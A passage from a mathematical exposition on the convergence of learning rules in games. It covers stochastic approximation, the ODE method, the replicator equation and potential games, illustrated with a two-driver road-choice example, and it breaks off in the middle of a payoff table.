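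The proof first has to show that the family of random paths is tight, meaning that for any δ > 0, some compact set of paths contains each of them with probability at least 1 − δ. Tightness rules out paths like sin(t/b), which stays between −1 and 1 but oscillates faster and faster as b shrinks, so it does not converge to a limiting path along any sequence of values of b going to 0. Under reward-inaction, with straight lines between rounds, each action probability changes by at most b during b units of time, so its slope never exceeds 1. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, paths with values between 0 and 1 and slopes of at most 1 form a compact set. Every path of the process lies in this set, so the family is tight. The piecewise constant version never differs from the straight-line version by more than b in any action probability, so it has the same limits.

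Tightness is harder to prove if the steps can be large. Kushner and Shwartz require uniform integrability, which means that values of H above a large size R add little to its average size, with a bound that holds for every b and every round. *Constant Step Stochastic Approximations Involving Differential Inclusions* (Bianchi, Hachem and Salim, 2017) shows why this is enough. During a time δ, the steps with H below R can move the path by at most about δR, and Markov's inequality bounds the chance that the other steps move it far.

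Because the family Q^b is tight, Prokhorov's theorem gives a sequence of step sizes going to 0 along which Q^b converges weakly to some random path Q*. So far we know only that Q* is continuous, with slopes of at most 1. It could still be random, and other sequences of step sizes could have other limits.

To identify Q*, Kushner and Shwartz use the martingale problem, which Daniel Stroock and S. R. S. Varadhan introduced. A martingale is a random process whose expected future change, given its past, is always zero, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Take any smooth function f of the strategies and expand its change over one round:

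E[f(Q(k+1)) − f(Q(k)) | Q(k)] = b·∇f(Q(k))·G(Q(k)) + error,

where the error is at most a constant C times b². The noise has mean zero, so it drops out of the leading term and survives only in the squares of the steps, which are of order b².

In the two-road game at x = 0.6, y = 0.4, with f = x² and b = 0.1, the leading term is 2 · 0.6 · 0.0016, or about 0.0019, and the squared steps add 0.00065, about a third as much. At b = 0.01 the leading term is ten times smaller and the contribution of the squared steps is a hundred times smaller, so they add only about a thirtieth of the leading term.

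Between times t and t + s there are about s/b rounds, so the errors add up to at most about C·b·s, which goes to 0. The leading terms add up to an integral. Let h be any bounded continuous function of the strategies at finitely many times up to t. Then

E[ h · ( f(Q^b(t+s)) − f(Q^b(t)) − ∫ ∇f(Q^b(u))·G(Q^b(u)) du ) ] → 0,

where the integral runs from t to t + s. The factor h represents whatever somebody might know about the past, and the statement is that no such knowledge helps to predict the bracket. Everything inside the expectation is a bounded function of the path and is continuous at continuous paths, so weak convergence carries the statement over to Q*, for which the expectation is exactly 0. The process f(Q*(t)) − ∫ ∇f(Q*(u))·G(Q*(u)) du, with the integral now from 0 to t, is therefore a martingale for every smooth f. This is what it means for Q* to solve the martingale problem.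 In its general form the problem also includes second derivatives of f, which describe random diffusion. Here that part has vanished along with the b² terms.

It remains to get from the martingale to the ODE. Let f be the probability q_ℓ of one action, and define

M(t) = q*_ℓ(t) − q*_ℓ(0) − ∫ G_ℓ(Q*(u)) du, with the integral from 0 to t.

M is a martingale that starts at 0, and its slope is at most 2 in size, since q*_ℓ has slope at most 1 in size and G_ℓ is at most 1 in size. Changes of a martingale over separate time intervals are uncorrelated, so if we cut the interval from 0 to t into n equal pieces, E[M(t)²] is the sum of the n mean squared changes, each at most (2t/n)². The total is at most 4t²/n for every n, so M(t) = 0. The same argument shows that any martingale with bounded slope is constant. Since M stays at 0, Q* satisfies the replicator equation with probability 1.

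The last step uses uniqueness. The right-hand side of the replicator equation is a polynomial, so on the bounded set of profiles it satisfies the Lipschitz condition, meaning that the velocities at two profiles differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. By the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem, the equation has exactly one solution Q(t) starting from Q(0), so every convergent sequence of paths has Q(t) as its limit. If the whole family did not converge to Q(t), the expected value of some test function would stay away from its limiting value along some sequence of step sizes. But by tightness this sequence has a subsequence along which the paths converge to Q(t), which is a contradiction.

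Bianchi and colleagues replace the martingale problem with a direct bound on the noise. The sum of b·(H(k) − G(Q(k))) over the T/b rounds up to time T is a martingale, with variance of order b² · T/b = bT. Doob's inequality extends the bound from the sum's final value to its largest value up to time T. In the two-road game, noise of the size found at (0.6, 0.4) accumulates over one unit of ODE time to a standard deviation of about 0.08 at b = 0.1 and 0.008 at b = 0.001, although the smaller b takes a hundred times as many rounds. This method is probably easier to follow for a rule whose limit is an ODE. The martingale problem is more useful when the limit is random, as when Kushner and Shwartz multiply the remaining error by 1/√b and obtain a Gaussian diffusion.

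The 2009 theorem of Bournez and Cohen assumes only that G is continuous and then cites the Cauchy–Lipschitz theorem, which requires G to be locally Lipschitz. Continuity alone does not guarantee a unique solution. For example, dq/dt = √q has a continuous right-hand side, but a solution that starts at 0 can stay there forever or leave at any time. For such an equation, the proof still shows that every limit is a solution, but different limits may be different solutions.

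The penalty-regulated rule from the previous section fails the Lipschitz condition at q = 0, where the slope of q·log q is infinite. However, the penalty keeps every probability above a positive floor. With two roads and T = 0.1, probabilities that start above about 0.00002 stay above roughly that level for all small b, and the Lipschitz condition holds in that region.

### The shorter route: the Stroock–Varadhan theorem

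Bournez and Cohen do not go through these steps. They check the conditions of a general theorem by Stroock and Varadhan about Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the present one. The strategy profile Q(k) is such a chain, because a fully distributed rule uses only the current strategy and the latest round. Write ΔQ for the change in one round, and define

- d_b(Q) = E[ΔQ | Q]/b, the drift per unit of ODE time,
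- a_b(Q) = E[ΔQ·ΔQᵀ | Q]/b, the matrix of mean squares and products of the changes, on the same time scale,
- J_b(Q) = P(|ΔQ| > ε | Q)/b, the rate of jumps larger than ε.

Suppose that as b goes to 0, d_b and a_b approach continuous functions d and a uniformly over all profiles, and J_b goes to 0 for every ε > 0. (The version Bournez and Cohen use also requires a bound on third moments.) Suppose also that the stochastic differential equation

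dX = d(X) dt + σ(X) dB, with σσᵀ = a,

where B is Brownian motion, has a solution whose distribution is unique for each starting point. Then the interpolated process converges weakly to that solution.

For reward-inaction, d_b equals G for every b, so there is nothing to prove about the drift. At (0.6, 0.4) in the two-road game, the quantities for the first driver are:

| Step size b | Drift of x | Mean square of the change in x, divided by b | Largest change in x in one round |
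|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.0065 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.00065 | 0.004 |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.000065 | 0.0004 |

The mean square is of order b, so a = 0. No step is larger than a constant times b, so J_b is exactly 0 once b is small enough. With a = 0, the Brownian term disappears and the stochastic equation becomes the mean ODE. If the steps were of size √b and only their average were of size b, the mean squares would not vanish as b goes to 0, and the limit would be a random diffusion.

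Bournez and Cohen's check of the condition on jumps has a gap. They argue that jumps must vanish because strategies have to remain valid probabilities, but a strategy can jump from one end of the set of valid strategies to the other without leaving it. Their theorem lets F depend on b and on extra randomness, so it allows a rule with such jumps. After each round, the driver has probability b·r of switching permanently to the road just taken, and otherwise nothing changes.

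The average change under this rule is b·r(e_s − q), as in reward-inaction, so the mean ODE is again the replicator equation. From (0.6, 0.4) its solution leads to (1, 0), where the drivers use different roads. But the drivers do not follow this solution. At b = 0.1, one driver commits to a road after about ten mornings and the other some time later. As b → 0, the probability that they end up permanently on the same road tends to 6/19, nearly a third.

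The theorem therefore needs one more assumption, for instance that F stays below a bound that does not depend on b. All five rules in the earlier comparison satisfy it. But the example shows that a common shortcut, computing the mean ODE of a new rule and assuming the process follows it, can fail.

### What the theorem guarantees

The conclusion is that for every time T and every distance δ > 0,

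P( max over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of |Q^b(t) − Q(t)| > δ ) → 0 as b → 0.

With T = 10 and b = 0.01, this concerns the first thousand mornings.

T has to be fixed before b goes to 0. Kushner and Shwartz illustrate why with the path max(0, t − 1/ε), where ε is the step size. On any bounded interval the path is zero once ε is small enough, so it converges to the zero path, but for every ε it eventually grows without limit. Similarly, if the drivers start at the coin flip (1/2, 1/2), the ODE solution stays there, but noise eventually pushes the drivers away.

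The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so, as Bournez and Cohen point out, it does not show how small b must be for a given accuracy. Li, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Weak Convergence Rates for Partial-Sum Processes of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation*, note the same problem with a related limit theorem for shrinking steps and give an explicit bound. *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) covers finite-time convergence and tail bounds for a fixed step size.

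### Shrinking the steps instead

Much of the literature on stochastic approximation lets the step size fall over time. In round k the players use b_k, where the sum of all b_k is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with b_k = 1/k. The reward is almost-sure convergence, which means that with probability 1 the one sequence of strategies the players actually produce has the stated limit behaviour. A constant step generally cannot achieve this, because every round adds fresh noise of about the same size. (Reward-inaction is a partial exception, as its noise dies out near corners.)

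Because the steps b_k have an infinite sum, the process can cover any amount of ODE time, which now advances by b_k in round k. The accumulated noise is a martingale whose variance is at most a constant times the sum of b_k². Because that sum is finite, the accumulated noise converges, and the noise still to come after a late round is small. Borkar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, express the result by repeatedly restarting the ODE from the current state. The largest gap between the process and the restarted solution over a stretch of fixed length goes to 0 with probability 1 as the restarts come later. With a constant step b, the approximation improves only as b goes to 0, whereas here it improves as the same run goes on.

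Michel Benaïm's dynamical-systems approach uses this to find where the strategies can end up. Their set of limit points must be internally chain transitive. *Occupation Measures in the ODE Method* (Katselis, 2026) defines such a set as one that is compact, connected and invariant under the ODE, and in which one can get from any point to any other by following solutions for long stretches inside the set, with arbitrarily small jumps between the stretches. A single rest point is such a set, and so is a closed cycle. The solution that leads from the coin flip to (1, 0) is not, even with both endpoints included, because small jumps cannot bring the drivers back against the flow.

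Learning rules easily meet most of the conditions. *Interacting Stochastic Systems with Agent-Based Sampling and Connection-Based Reinforcement* (2026) requires a Lipschitz velocity, noise with mean zero and controlled variance, the two conditions on the steps, and iterates that stay bounded, as strategies do by definition. It also allows an additional error that goes to 0, which covers the perturbed rule of Bournez and Cohen because its random push has an average effect proportional to the step size. If, in addition, the solutions of the ODE have no limit points except its rest points, and these are isolated, the process converges to one of the rest points, possibly a different one in each run. The two-road game has five rest points, the four corners and the coin flip, and the theorem does not determine which one the drivers will reach.

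Decreasing steps can make learning slow. With b_k = 1/k, the first 10 units of ODE time take about 12,000 rounds and the first 20 units about 270 million. With a constant b of 0.01, they take 1,000 and 2,000. The step b_k = k^(−0.6) decreases more slowly, also satisfies both conditions, and covers 20 units in about 230 rounds, but its early steps are very large and the noise takes longer to fade. *On The Convergence of a Nash Seeking Algorithm* (2012) analyses one learning algorithm with both decreasing and constant steps and describes the same trade-off. The algorithm converges almost surely with decreasing steps, while constant steps make it converge faster but only in distribution.

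The choice between a constant b and a decreasing b_k should mostly depend on whether the game stays the same. Suppose the drivers have settled near different roads, with the first driver taking road A only 1% of the time, and road B closes on morning 10,000, so its payoff drops to 0. The first driver must now learn to share road A, where the payoff is about 1/3. Under the replicator equation, x needs about 14 units of time to rise from 0.01 to 1/2. That takes about 1,400 mornings with b = 0.01 and billions of mornings with b_k = 1/k.

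Kushner and Shwartz show that the constant-step theorem still holds under such changes if they happen at a rate comparable to the step size b, so that the environment changes noticeably over 1/b rounds but hardly at all over a few. The velocity in the ODE then depends on time as well as on the strategies. A constant step seems the obvious choice for wind farms or road traffic, where conditions keep changing. Shrinking steps suit a fixed game that the players have plenty of time to learn, or a computation that uses the players only to find an equilibrium.

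Some of the strongest recent results do not fit games very well under either scheme. For shrinking steps, Katselis proves that the share of rounds the process spends away from its limit goes to 0, and gives rates, but assumes that the ODE has one rest point that attracts every solution. The main results of Borkar and colleagues make a similar assumption. A game with two strict equilibria, such as the two-road game, violates these assumptions, so only the part of the theory about following the ODE carries over to it.

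### Discontinuous rules and boundaries

The proof needs the velocity G to vary continuously with the strategies. F may jump as the payoff or the action changes, because averaging over them usually smooths out the jumps. But G can be discontinuous if the rule switches behaviour when the strategy crosses a threshold.

For example, a designer might add a guard to reward-inaction to keep drivers away from the corners. While a driver's probability for either road is above 0.95, the driver ignores payoffs and moves a fraction b/10 of the way towards even odds. Suppose the second driver has y = 0.05. Just below x = 0.95, the first driver's velocity is 0.95 · 0.05 · 0.9/3, or about +0.014. Just above, it is about −0.045. A solution of the ODE that reaches 0.95 cannot continue. It cannot leave, because the velocities on both sides push it back to 0.95, and it cannot stay, because the velocity at 0.95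 is not zero.

A differential inclusion fixes this by allowing a set of velocities at each point instead of just one. At x = 0.95 the set contains everything between −0.045 and +0.014, including zero, so the solution can rest there. This matches the random process, in which the driver keeps crossing the threshold in small steps and spends about 24% of mornings above it, the share at which the two velocities average to zero.

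Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics*, state the corresponding theorem, due to Gregory Roth and William Sandholm. The set of velocities at each point must be non-empty, convex and bounded, and must contain the limits of velocities at points approaching it (a closed graph). Then, on any fixed time interval, the interpolated process stays close to some solution of the inclusion with probability approaching 1. The theorem refers to "some solution" because inclusions often have several from the same starting point.

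Aghaeeyan and Ramazi apply the theorem to a population of N agents in which one random agent at a time copies the strategy of the highest earners, so the step size is 1/N. The velocity jumps wherever the two strategies' best earnings are equal. Small populations of this kind can fluctuate forever. They prove that the solutions of the inclusion always converge to equilibria, so the fluctuations in the strategies' shares vanish as N grows. In their simulations with six types of agents, the gap between the highest and lowest shares late in the run shrank as N rose from 40 to 320. The rule is not fully distributed, because agents can see what others earn, but the mathematics is the same.

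Bianchi and colleagues prove a similar result for states that need not stay in a bounded set, which would matter for rules that store scores instead of probabilities. Teel, Goebel and Sanfelice show in *Stochastic approximations of differential inclusions* that, with shrinking steps, bounded solutions converge with probability 1 to the chain-recurrent part of the inclusion's global attractor, if it has one. *Multi-type random game dynamics* (2026) uses steps of 1/t and an inclusion for games with discontinuous dynamics.

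A rule that measures payoffs against a reference level can push a probability below 0, and the simplest repair is to move the strategy back to the nearest valid one. Kushner and Shwartz analyse such projections for a state that has to stay in a box. The projection leaves the ODE unchanged inside the box and, at the boundary, removes the part of the velocity that points outwards. Their proof treats the correction in each round as an extra term in the recursion, and shows that in the limit this term is zero inside the box and points inwards at the boundary.

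For the reference-level rule, cutting x off at 0 does not change the ODE. The cut happens only when x is smaller than about b and the driver still takes road A, so the average correction per round is at most x(b − x) ≤ b²/4. Dividing by b gives at most b/4, which goes to 0 as b does. But the cut changes the random process, because it can set a probability to exactly 0 for good, whereas plain reward-inaction never reaches 0 in finitely many rounds.

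A tighter box avoids this. If the drivers keep their probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, the projected ODE has only three rest points, which are the coin flip, (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95). At (0.95, 0.95), where both drivers usually take road A, the velocity points back into the box, so the drivers no longer get stuck at the bad corners. However, even well-coordinated drivers then collide on 9.5% of mornings. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) combines the two repairs in a projected differential inclusion, for players who learn only from comparisons between pairs of actions.

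### Noise with memory and irregular updates

So far the noise in each round has had mean zero given the current strategies. Weather that persists from day to day breaks this assumption. Suppose it adds 0.1 to the payoff of road A on dry days and subtracts 0.1 on wet days, and that it changes overnight with probability 0.1. Dry and wet days are equally common in the long run, but yesterday's weather helps to predict today's. Q(k) is then no longer a Markov chain, so the Stroock–Varadhan theorem does not apply to it directly.

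Kushner and Shwartz need only a weaker condition. Given everything known at the start of a long block of rounds, the expected average over the block must approach a fixed value. Their proof groups the rounds into blocks whose length goes to infinity as b goes to 0, while b times the length goes to 0. With b = 0.0001, for example, a block of 100 mornings changes each probability by at most 0.01 and usually contains about ten changes of weather. The strategies are nearly constant within the block while the weather averages out, so the ODE is the same as without weather.

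The noise still averages out more slowly than it would if each day's weather were independent. Over many mornings, the total effect of this weather has a standard deviation three times as large, so it takes nine times as many mornings to average out equally well. If wet and dry spells lasted about as long as the learning, around 1/b mornings, they would not average out, and the ODE would have to include the weather as a changing condition.

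The noise may also depend on what the players do, for example when heavy use does lasting damage to a road's surface. Borkar and colleagues handle this case for step sizes that shrink over time. They first hold the strategies fixed, let the noise settle into its long-run distribution, and average the step over that distribution to get the velocity. They then use Poisson's equation to split each round's deviation from this average into three parts. The first has mean zero given the past, the second nearly cancels when summed over the rounds, and the third shrinks with the step size.

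Sometimes the rule itself has memory, such as the running average of past payoffs in Chasparis's rule. If the stored number also moves in steps proportional to b, one can add it to the state, and the original proof works for the larger state.

If each player updates with a fixed probability, independently in each round, the strategies remain a Markov chain with small steps, and the proof works as before. A regular timetable requires averaging over blocks of rounds again. Suppose the second driver stays at home on weekends. The first driver then has both roads free and gets 2/3 on either. Weekend trips still move the first driver's strategy towards whichever road was taken, but they add only noise and no drift. Averaged over a week, the advantage of road A for the first driver is therefore 5/7 of (1 − 2y)/3. The second driver updates on only five days out of seven, so that driver's velocity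 is also multiplied by 5/7. The pair follow the same solution as before but take 7/5 as long.

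## Checking whether the game is one in which the average motion settles

For reward-inaction, the mean ODE is the replicator equation, dq_ℓ/dt = q_ℓ(u_ℓ − ū). Some facts about its rest points hold in every finite game, but its solutions do not converge in every game. The usual way to prove convergence is to find a function that increases along every non-constant solution.

### Rest points in any finite game

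The velocity q_ℓ(u_ℓ − ū) is zero if the player never uses action ℓ, or if ℓ earns the player's average. A profile is therefore a rest point when, for each player, all the actions the player uses earn the same. Every corner and every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. At a rest point that is not an equilibrium, some player has an unused action that would earn more than the ones in use.

Such a rest point is unstable. If the unused action ℓ beats the average there, then by continuity it beats the average by at least some ε > 0 at every nearby profile. If a solution starts nearby with a tiny positive q_ℓ, then q_ℓ grows at least as fast as e^(εt) while the solution stays nearby, so the solution must leave the neighbourhood. Bournez and Cohen use this argument to show that every stable rest point, one that solutions stay close to if they start close enough, is a Nash equilibrium. At (1, 1) in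 the two-road game, where both drivers take road A, a driver would earn 1/3 more by switching to road B. If each driver takes B with probability 0.01, that probability at first grows by a factor of e about every three units of ODE time.

The argument also covers unstable limits. If a solution starts with every action in play and converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some action would beat the average by ε from some time on and its probability would grow past 1. Drivers who start at (0.9, 0.9) follow the diagonal down to the coin flip and never go to (1, 1). (The random process can still get stuck at such a corner, as the next section explains.)

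Strict equilibria attract. Let s be a player's action at a strict equilibrium and z the probability that the player does something else. Near the equilibrium, s beats each of the player's other actions by at least some ε, so u_s − ū ≥ εz and

dz/dt = −(1 − z)(u_s − ū) ≤ −ε(1 − z)z.

This holds for every player at once, so all the deviations shrink exponentially and the solution stays in the neighbourhood. In the two-road game the region of attraction is large. Along any solution, x(1 − x) stays a fixed multiple of y(1 − y), because the logarithms of both change at the rate (1 − 2x)(1 − 2y)/3. Solutions that start inside the square with x > y end at (1, 0), and those with x < y end at (0, 1).

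A set of corners can also attract as a group. A sink equilibrium is a set of pure profiles in which players can get from any profile to any other through improving moves, one player at a time, and no improving move leads out. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) reports that the corresponding region attracts when the set is exactly the profiles of a smaller game, and gives examples of other sink equilibria that do not attract. A strict equilibrium is the simplest attracting sink equilibrium.

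Mixed equilibria behave differently. Pick one of a player's actions, m, and write v_ℓ = log(q_ℓ/q_m) for each of the others. Then

dv_ℓ/dt = u_ℓ − u_m.

The right-hand side depends only on the other players' strategies, so no coordinate's velocity depends on that coordinate itself. By Liouville's theorem, the motion preserves volume in the v coordinates. A mixed equilibrium therefore cannot attract a whole neighbourhood, because the neighbourhood's volume would have to shrink to zero. The replicator equation never brings back an unused action, so the same argument applies to a face, on which some actions have probability 0. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) states that no attracting set lies in the interior of the strategy space. Bournez and Cohen state that no closed set in the interior of a face is attracting. Their version has to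 exclude corners, which are also faces, because a corner attracts if it is a strict equilibrium.

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) traces a slightly different form of the result through several decades of work. In this form, the linearised dynamics at a mixed equilibrium have zero trace, so the growth rates add up to zero and cannot all be negative. At the coin flip in the two-road game, for example, the difference x − y grows at rate 1/6 and the sum x + y returns to 1 at the same rate. In some games the growth rates are purely imaginary and solutions circle the mixed equilibrium, as a later section describes.

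A designer who wants players to learn a mixed equilibrium therefore needs another rule. Under the penalty-regulated rule, the equation becomes dv_ℓ/dt = u_ℓ − u_m − T·v_ℓ, and the extra term −T·v_ℓ shrinks volume. The two rates at the coin flip become 1/6 − T and −1/6 − T, so the coin flip attracts nearby play when T exceeds 1/6, the threshold found earlier.

### Why potential games settle

Let φ assign a number to every pure profile. Suppose player i changes action while the others stay put, and write Δu_i and Δφ for the resulting changes in i's payoff and in φ. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who introduced potential games in 1996, distinguished several cases:

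- φ is an exact potential if Δu_i = Δφ for every such change.
- φ is a weighted potential if Δu_i = w_i·Δφ, where each player has a fixed positive weight w_i.
- φ is an ordinal potential if Δu_i and Δφ always have the same sign.

In the two-road game, the common payoff is an exact potential. If players scale their payoffs by different constants, as reward-inaction allows, the common payoff becomes a weighted potential.

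Let Φ(Q) be the average of φ when the players draw their actions from Q. Fix a player i and write Φ_ℓ for this average when i plays ℓ for certain. Then Φ = Σ_ℓ q_ℓ Φ_ℓ. The weighted condition is a linear equation, so it still holds after averaging over the others' actions:

u_ℓ − u_k = w_i(Φ_ℓ − Φ_k).

Φ_ℓ is therefore u_ℓ/w_i plus a number that is the same for all of i's actions. That number drops out below, because the velocities of a player's probabilities add up to zero. The motion of player i changes Φ at the rate

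Σ_ℓ Φ_ℓ q_ℓ(u_ℓ − ū) = (1/w_i)·Σ_ℓ q_ℓ u_ℓ(u_ℓ − ū) = Var_i/w_i,

where Var_i is the variance of i's payoffs across i's own actions. Adding up the players gives

dΦ/dt = Σ_i Var_i/w_i.

This is never negative, and it is zero only if all the actions each player uses earn that player the same payoff, which is the condition for a rest point. Φ is therefore a Lyapunov function. Different step sizes or update probabilities only multiply the terms by positive constants, so the argument still holds.

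In the two-road game Φ = (1 + x + y − 2xy)/3, and

dΦ/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)²/9 + y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)²/9.

At (0.6, 0.4), Φ is about 0.507 and increases at a rate of about 0.0021. It climbs toward 2/3 as the drivers separate. Along a solution that starts on the diagonal, Φ either stays level or climbs toward 1/2, its value at the coin flip.

Since Φ is bounded and never falls along a solution, it approaches a limit. Suppose the solution kept returning arbitrarily close to a point that is not a rest point. Starting from that point, Φ would rise above its limit, and by continuity the same would happen from nearby points. The solution would then carry Φ above its own limit, which is impossible. So a solution can accumulate only at rest points, and Bournez and Cohen prove that its set of limit points is connected and that Φ is constant on it. If the rest points are isolated, this set is a single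 point and the solution converges to it. When every action starts with positive probability, the limit is a Nash equilibrium by the earlier argument.

In exact and weighted potential games, each solution converges to a single point even when the rest points are not isolated. Substituting q_ℓ = z_ℓ² puts every player's strategy on a sphere and turns the replicator equation into steepest ascent of a polynomial, up to a constant factor per player. A theorem of Stanisław Łojasiewicz then rules out solutions that drift forever along a curve of rest points.

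With a small change, the proof also covers the penalty-regulated rule. The rule's ODE is the replicator equation with u_ℓ replaced by u_ℓ − T·log q_ℓ. Along its solutions, Φ + T·Σ_i H_i/w_i rises, where H_i is player i's entropy. The rate is again a sum of variances, now of the modified payoffs, so in potential games this rule settles at logit equilibria.

A game's potential can rise while the players' total payoff falls. If mutual defection gives each player 0.1, Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma has an exact potential equal to 0 if both cooperate, 0.3 if one defects and 0.4 if both do. Going from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, the potential rises from 0 to 0.4 while the total payoff falls from 1 to 0.2.

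### The potential in actual rounds of play

The formula for dΦ/dt applies to the ODE, but real players move in discrete steps. If one randomly chosen player updates per round, the product terms discussed earlier do not arise, and under plain reward-inaction the expected change in Φ is exactly b·Σ_i p_i·Var_i/w_i, where p_i is the probability that player i updates. The expected potential therefore never falls, whatever valid step size is used.

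When players update simultaneously, the payoff in a potential game need not rise in expectation. *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* (2024) shows this for a constant learning rate when all players choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their past payoffs. With suitably decreasing rates, the algorithm converges almost surely to Nash equilibria in these games.

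The analysis is simpler when players see the expected payoffs of all their actions, including those they did not take. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, study a family of rules that maximise accumulated payoff minus a penalty for extreme strategies. The family includes exponential weights, whose small-step limit is the replicator equation. They prove that the potential never falls, even if all players update at once, provided the learning rate is at most 1/L, where L measures how fast the potential's gradient can change. They also show that reaching an approximate equilibrium can still take a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions, and note that low regret alone does not guarantee convergence to equilibrium in a potential game.

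Other learning rules also work in potential games. *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (2017) reports that in almost every weighted potential game, the continuous-time best-response dynamic converges to a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point. *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (2024) adapts the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for constrained optimisation, for players who see only their own noisy costs.

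### Finding a potential

A finite game has an exact potential if the movers' gains add up to zero around every cycle of four profiles in which two players alternately switch and switch back. In the two-road game, starting with both drivers on A, the gains are 1/3, −1/3, 1/3 and −1/3. If one driver wanted to share a road and the other wanted to be alone, the four gains could all be positive, and the game would have no potential of any of the three types. For a weighted potential, the conditions are linear in the values of φ and in the numbers 1/w_i, so a designer with a payoff table can look for one with linear programming.

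Games with a common payoff are the easiest case, since the payoff is the potential. *Regular Potential Games* (2017) points out that every weighted potential game has the same best responses, including in mixed strategies, as the common-payoff game in which every player receives the potential.

Congestion games are the best-known practical class of potential games. Each player picks a set of resources, such as the road segments of a route, and incurs for each resource r a cost C_r(n) that depends on the number n of its users. In 1973 Robert Rosenthal found the potential, which is the sum over all resources of C_r(1) + C_r(2) + … + C_r(n), where n is the current number of users of r. A player who switches from r to r′ removes the last term from the sum for r and adds a new last term to the sum for r′, so the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost. In the two-road game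 with costs of 1 alone and 2 shared, the potential is 2 when the drivers separate and 3 when they share. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that every exact potential game is equivalent to a congestion game.

In linear load balancing, tasks of different sizes share machines of different speeds. Task i has size a_i, machine k has speed s_k, and each task's cost is the total size on its machine divided by the speed. The potential, in terms of costs, is

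F = Σ_k (1/s_k)·½·(L_k² + Σ a_j²),

where L_k is the total size on machine k and the inner sum runs over its tasks. If task i moves, F changes by a_i times the change in i's cost, so −F is a weighted potential in which a task's weight is proportional to 1/a_i.

Cohen's *Distributed Learning of Equilibria in a Scheduling Problem* gives an example with tasks of sizes 1, 3, 3 and 2 on two identical machines. When the task of size 2 is alone on one machine, the loads are 7 and 2 and F is 38. If the task of size 1 moves, its cost and F both fall by 4. If a task of size 3 moves instead, its cost falls by 2 but F falls by 6.

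After the task of size 1 moves, the loads are 6 and 3. This is a pure Nash equilibrium, but it is not strict, because a task of size 3 would face a load of 6 on either machine. If that task randomizes between the machines while the other tasks stay put, every mixture is a rest point. The equilibrium therefore does not attract all nearby profiles, and a program that assumes rest points are isolated would be wrong about this game.

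For mixed strategies Cohen gives the expected potential,

F(Q) = Σ_k (1/s_k)·[½(Σ_j q_jk a_j)² + Σ_j q_jk a_j²(1 − q_jk/2)],

with q_jk the probability that task j uses machine k. If one of n tasks updates per round, F falls on average by (b/n)·Σ_i a_i·Var_i, where Var_i is the variance of task i's expected costs across machines. The slides identify the points where this is zero with Nash equilibria, but the variance is also zero at every corner.

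Bournez and Cohen also mention weighted congestion games, in which players of different sizes use several resources. The linear cost matters because, with nonlinear costs, some of these games have no pure equilibrium and therefore no potential.

A very large population makes the problem easier in one respect. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Krichene, Drighès and Bayen, 2014) treats players as a continuum, so no individual affects the congestion. Rosenthal's sum becomes Σ_r ∫ C_r(u) du, with each integral running from 0 to the load on r. If costs never fall as load rises, this function is convex and its minimisers are the equilibria, so there are no bad local optima. For example, drivers choosing between two identical roads split evenly at equilibrium, and that split attracts nearby states. The result on mixed equilibria does not rule this out, because a population's own shares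 now affect its payoffs and the motion no longer preserves volume. The paper proves that the population's strategies converge for rules that approximate the replicator equation, including exponential weights with decreasing rates. For general low-regret rules, it proves only that long-run averages converge.

### Ordinal potential games

Ordinal potentials arise easily. An exact potential game with noiseless payoffs generally keeps only an ordinal potential when a designer applies a curved increasing function to those payoffs. Bournez and Cohen state in their Theorem 4 that an ordinal potential is enough, with the expected potential Φ as the Lyapunov function for the replicator equation.

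Their proof writes dΦ/dt as a sum, over players and pairs of actions, of a nonnegative factor times

(Φ_ℓ − Φ_k)(u_ℓ − u_k).

They argue that each product is nonnegative because the game is ordinal. But the definition only requires the payoff gain and the change in φ to have the same sign when all the other players use pure actions, and here the others are mixing. Suppose switching from k to ℓ raises a player's payoff by 10 against one of an opponent's actions and lowers it by 1 against another, while φ rises by 1 in the first case and falls by 2 in the second. The signs agree in each case, but against an even mix of the two actions the payoff gain is 4.5 and the change in φ is −0.5, so their product is negative.

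The following game has these numbers, with payoffs divided by 10:

| Row, column | Row player's payoff | Column player's payoff | φ | A better φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Top, right | 0 | 0 | −1 | 9 |
| Bottom, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

If both players mix evenly, the column player is indifferent and the row player drifts towards top. Φ then falls at a rate of about 0.056, so it is not a Lyapunov function. The replicator equation still converges in this game because the function in the last column is a weighted potential: its changes are 20 times the row player's gains and 11 times the column player's.

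In larger games there may be no better φ. Let drivers 3 and 4 play the two-road game with each other, and let drivers 1 and 2 also choose between roads A and B, with payoffs that depend on driver 3's choice. Their gains from taking A instead of B, in tenths, are:

| Gain from taking A | Driver 3 on A | Driver 3 on B | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1, if driver 2 is on A | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Driver 1, if driver 2 is on B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
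| Driver 2, if driver 1 is on A | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Driver 2, if driver 1 is on B | +1 | +1 | +1 |

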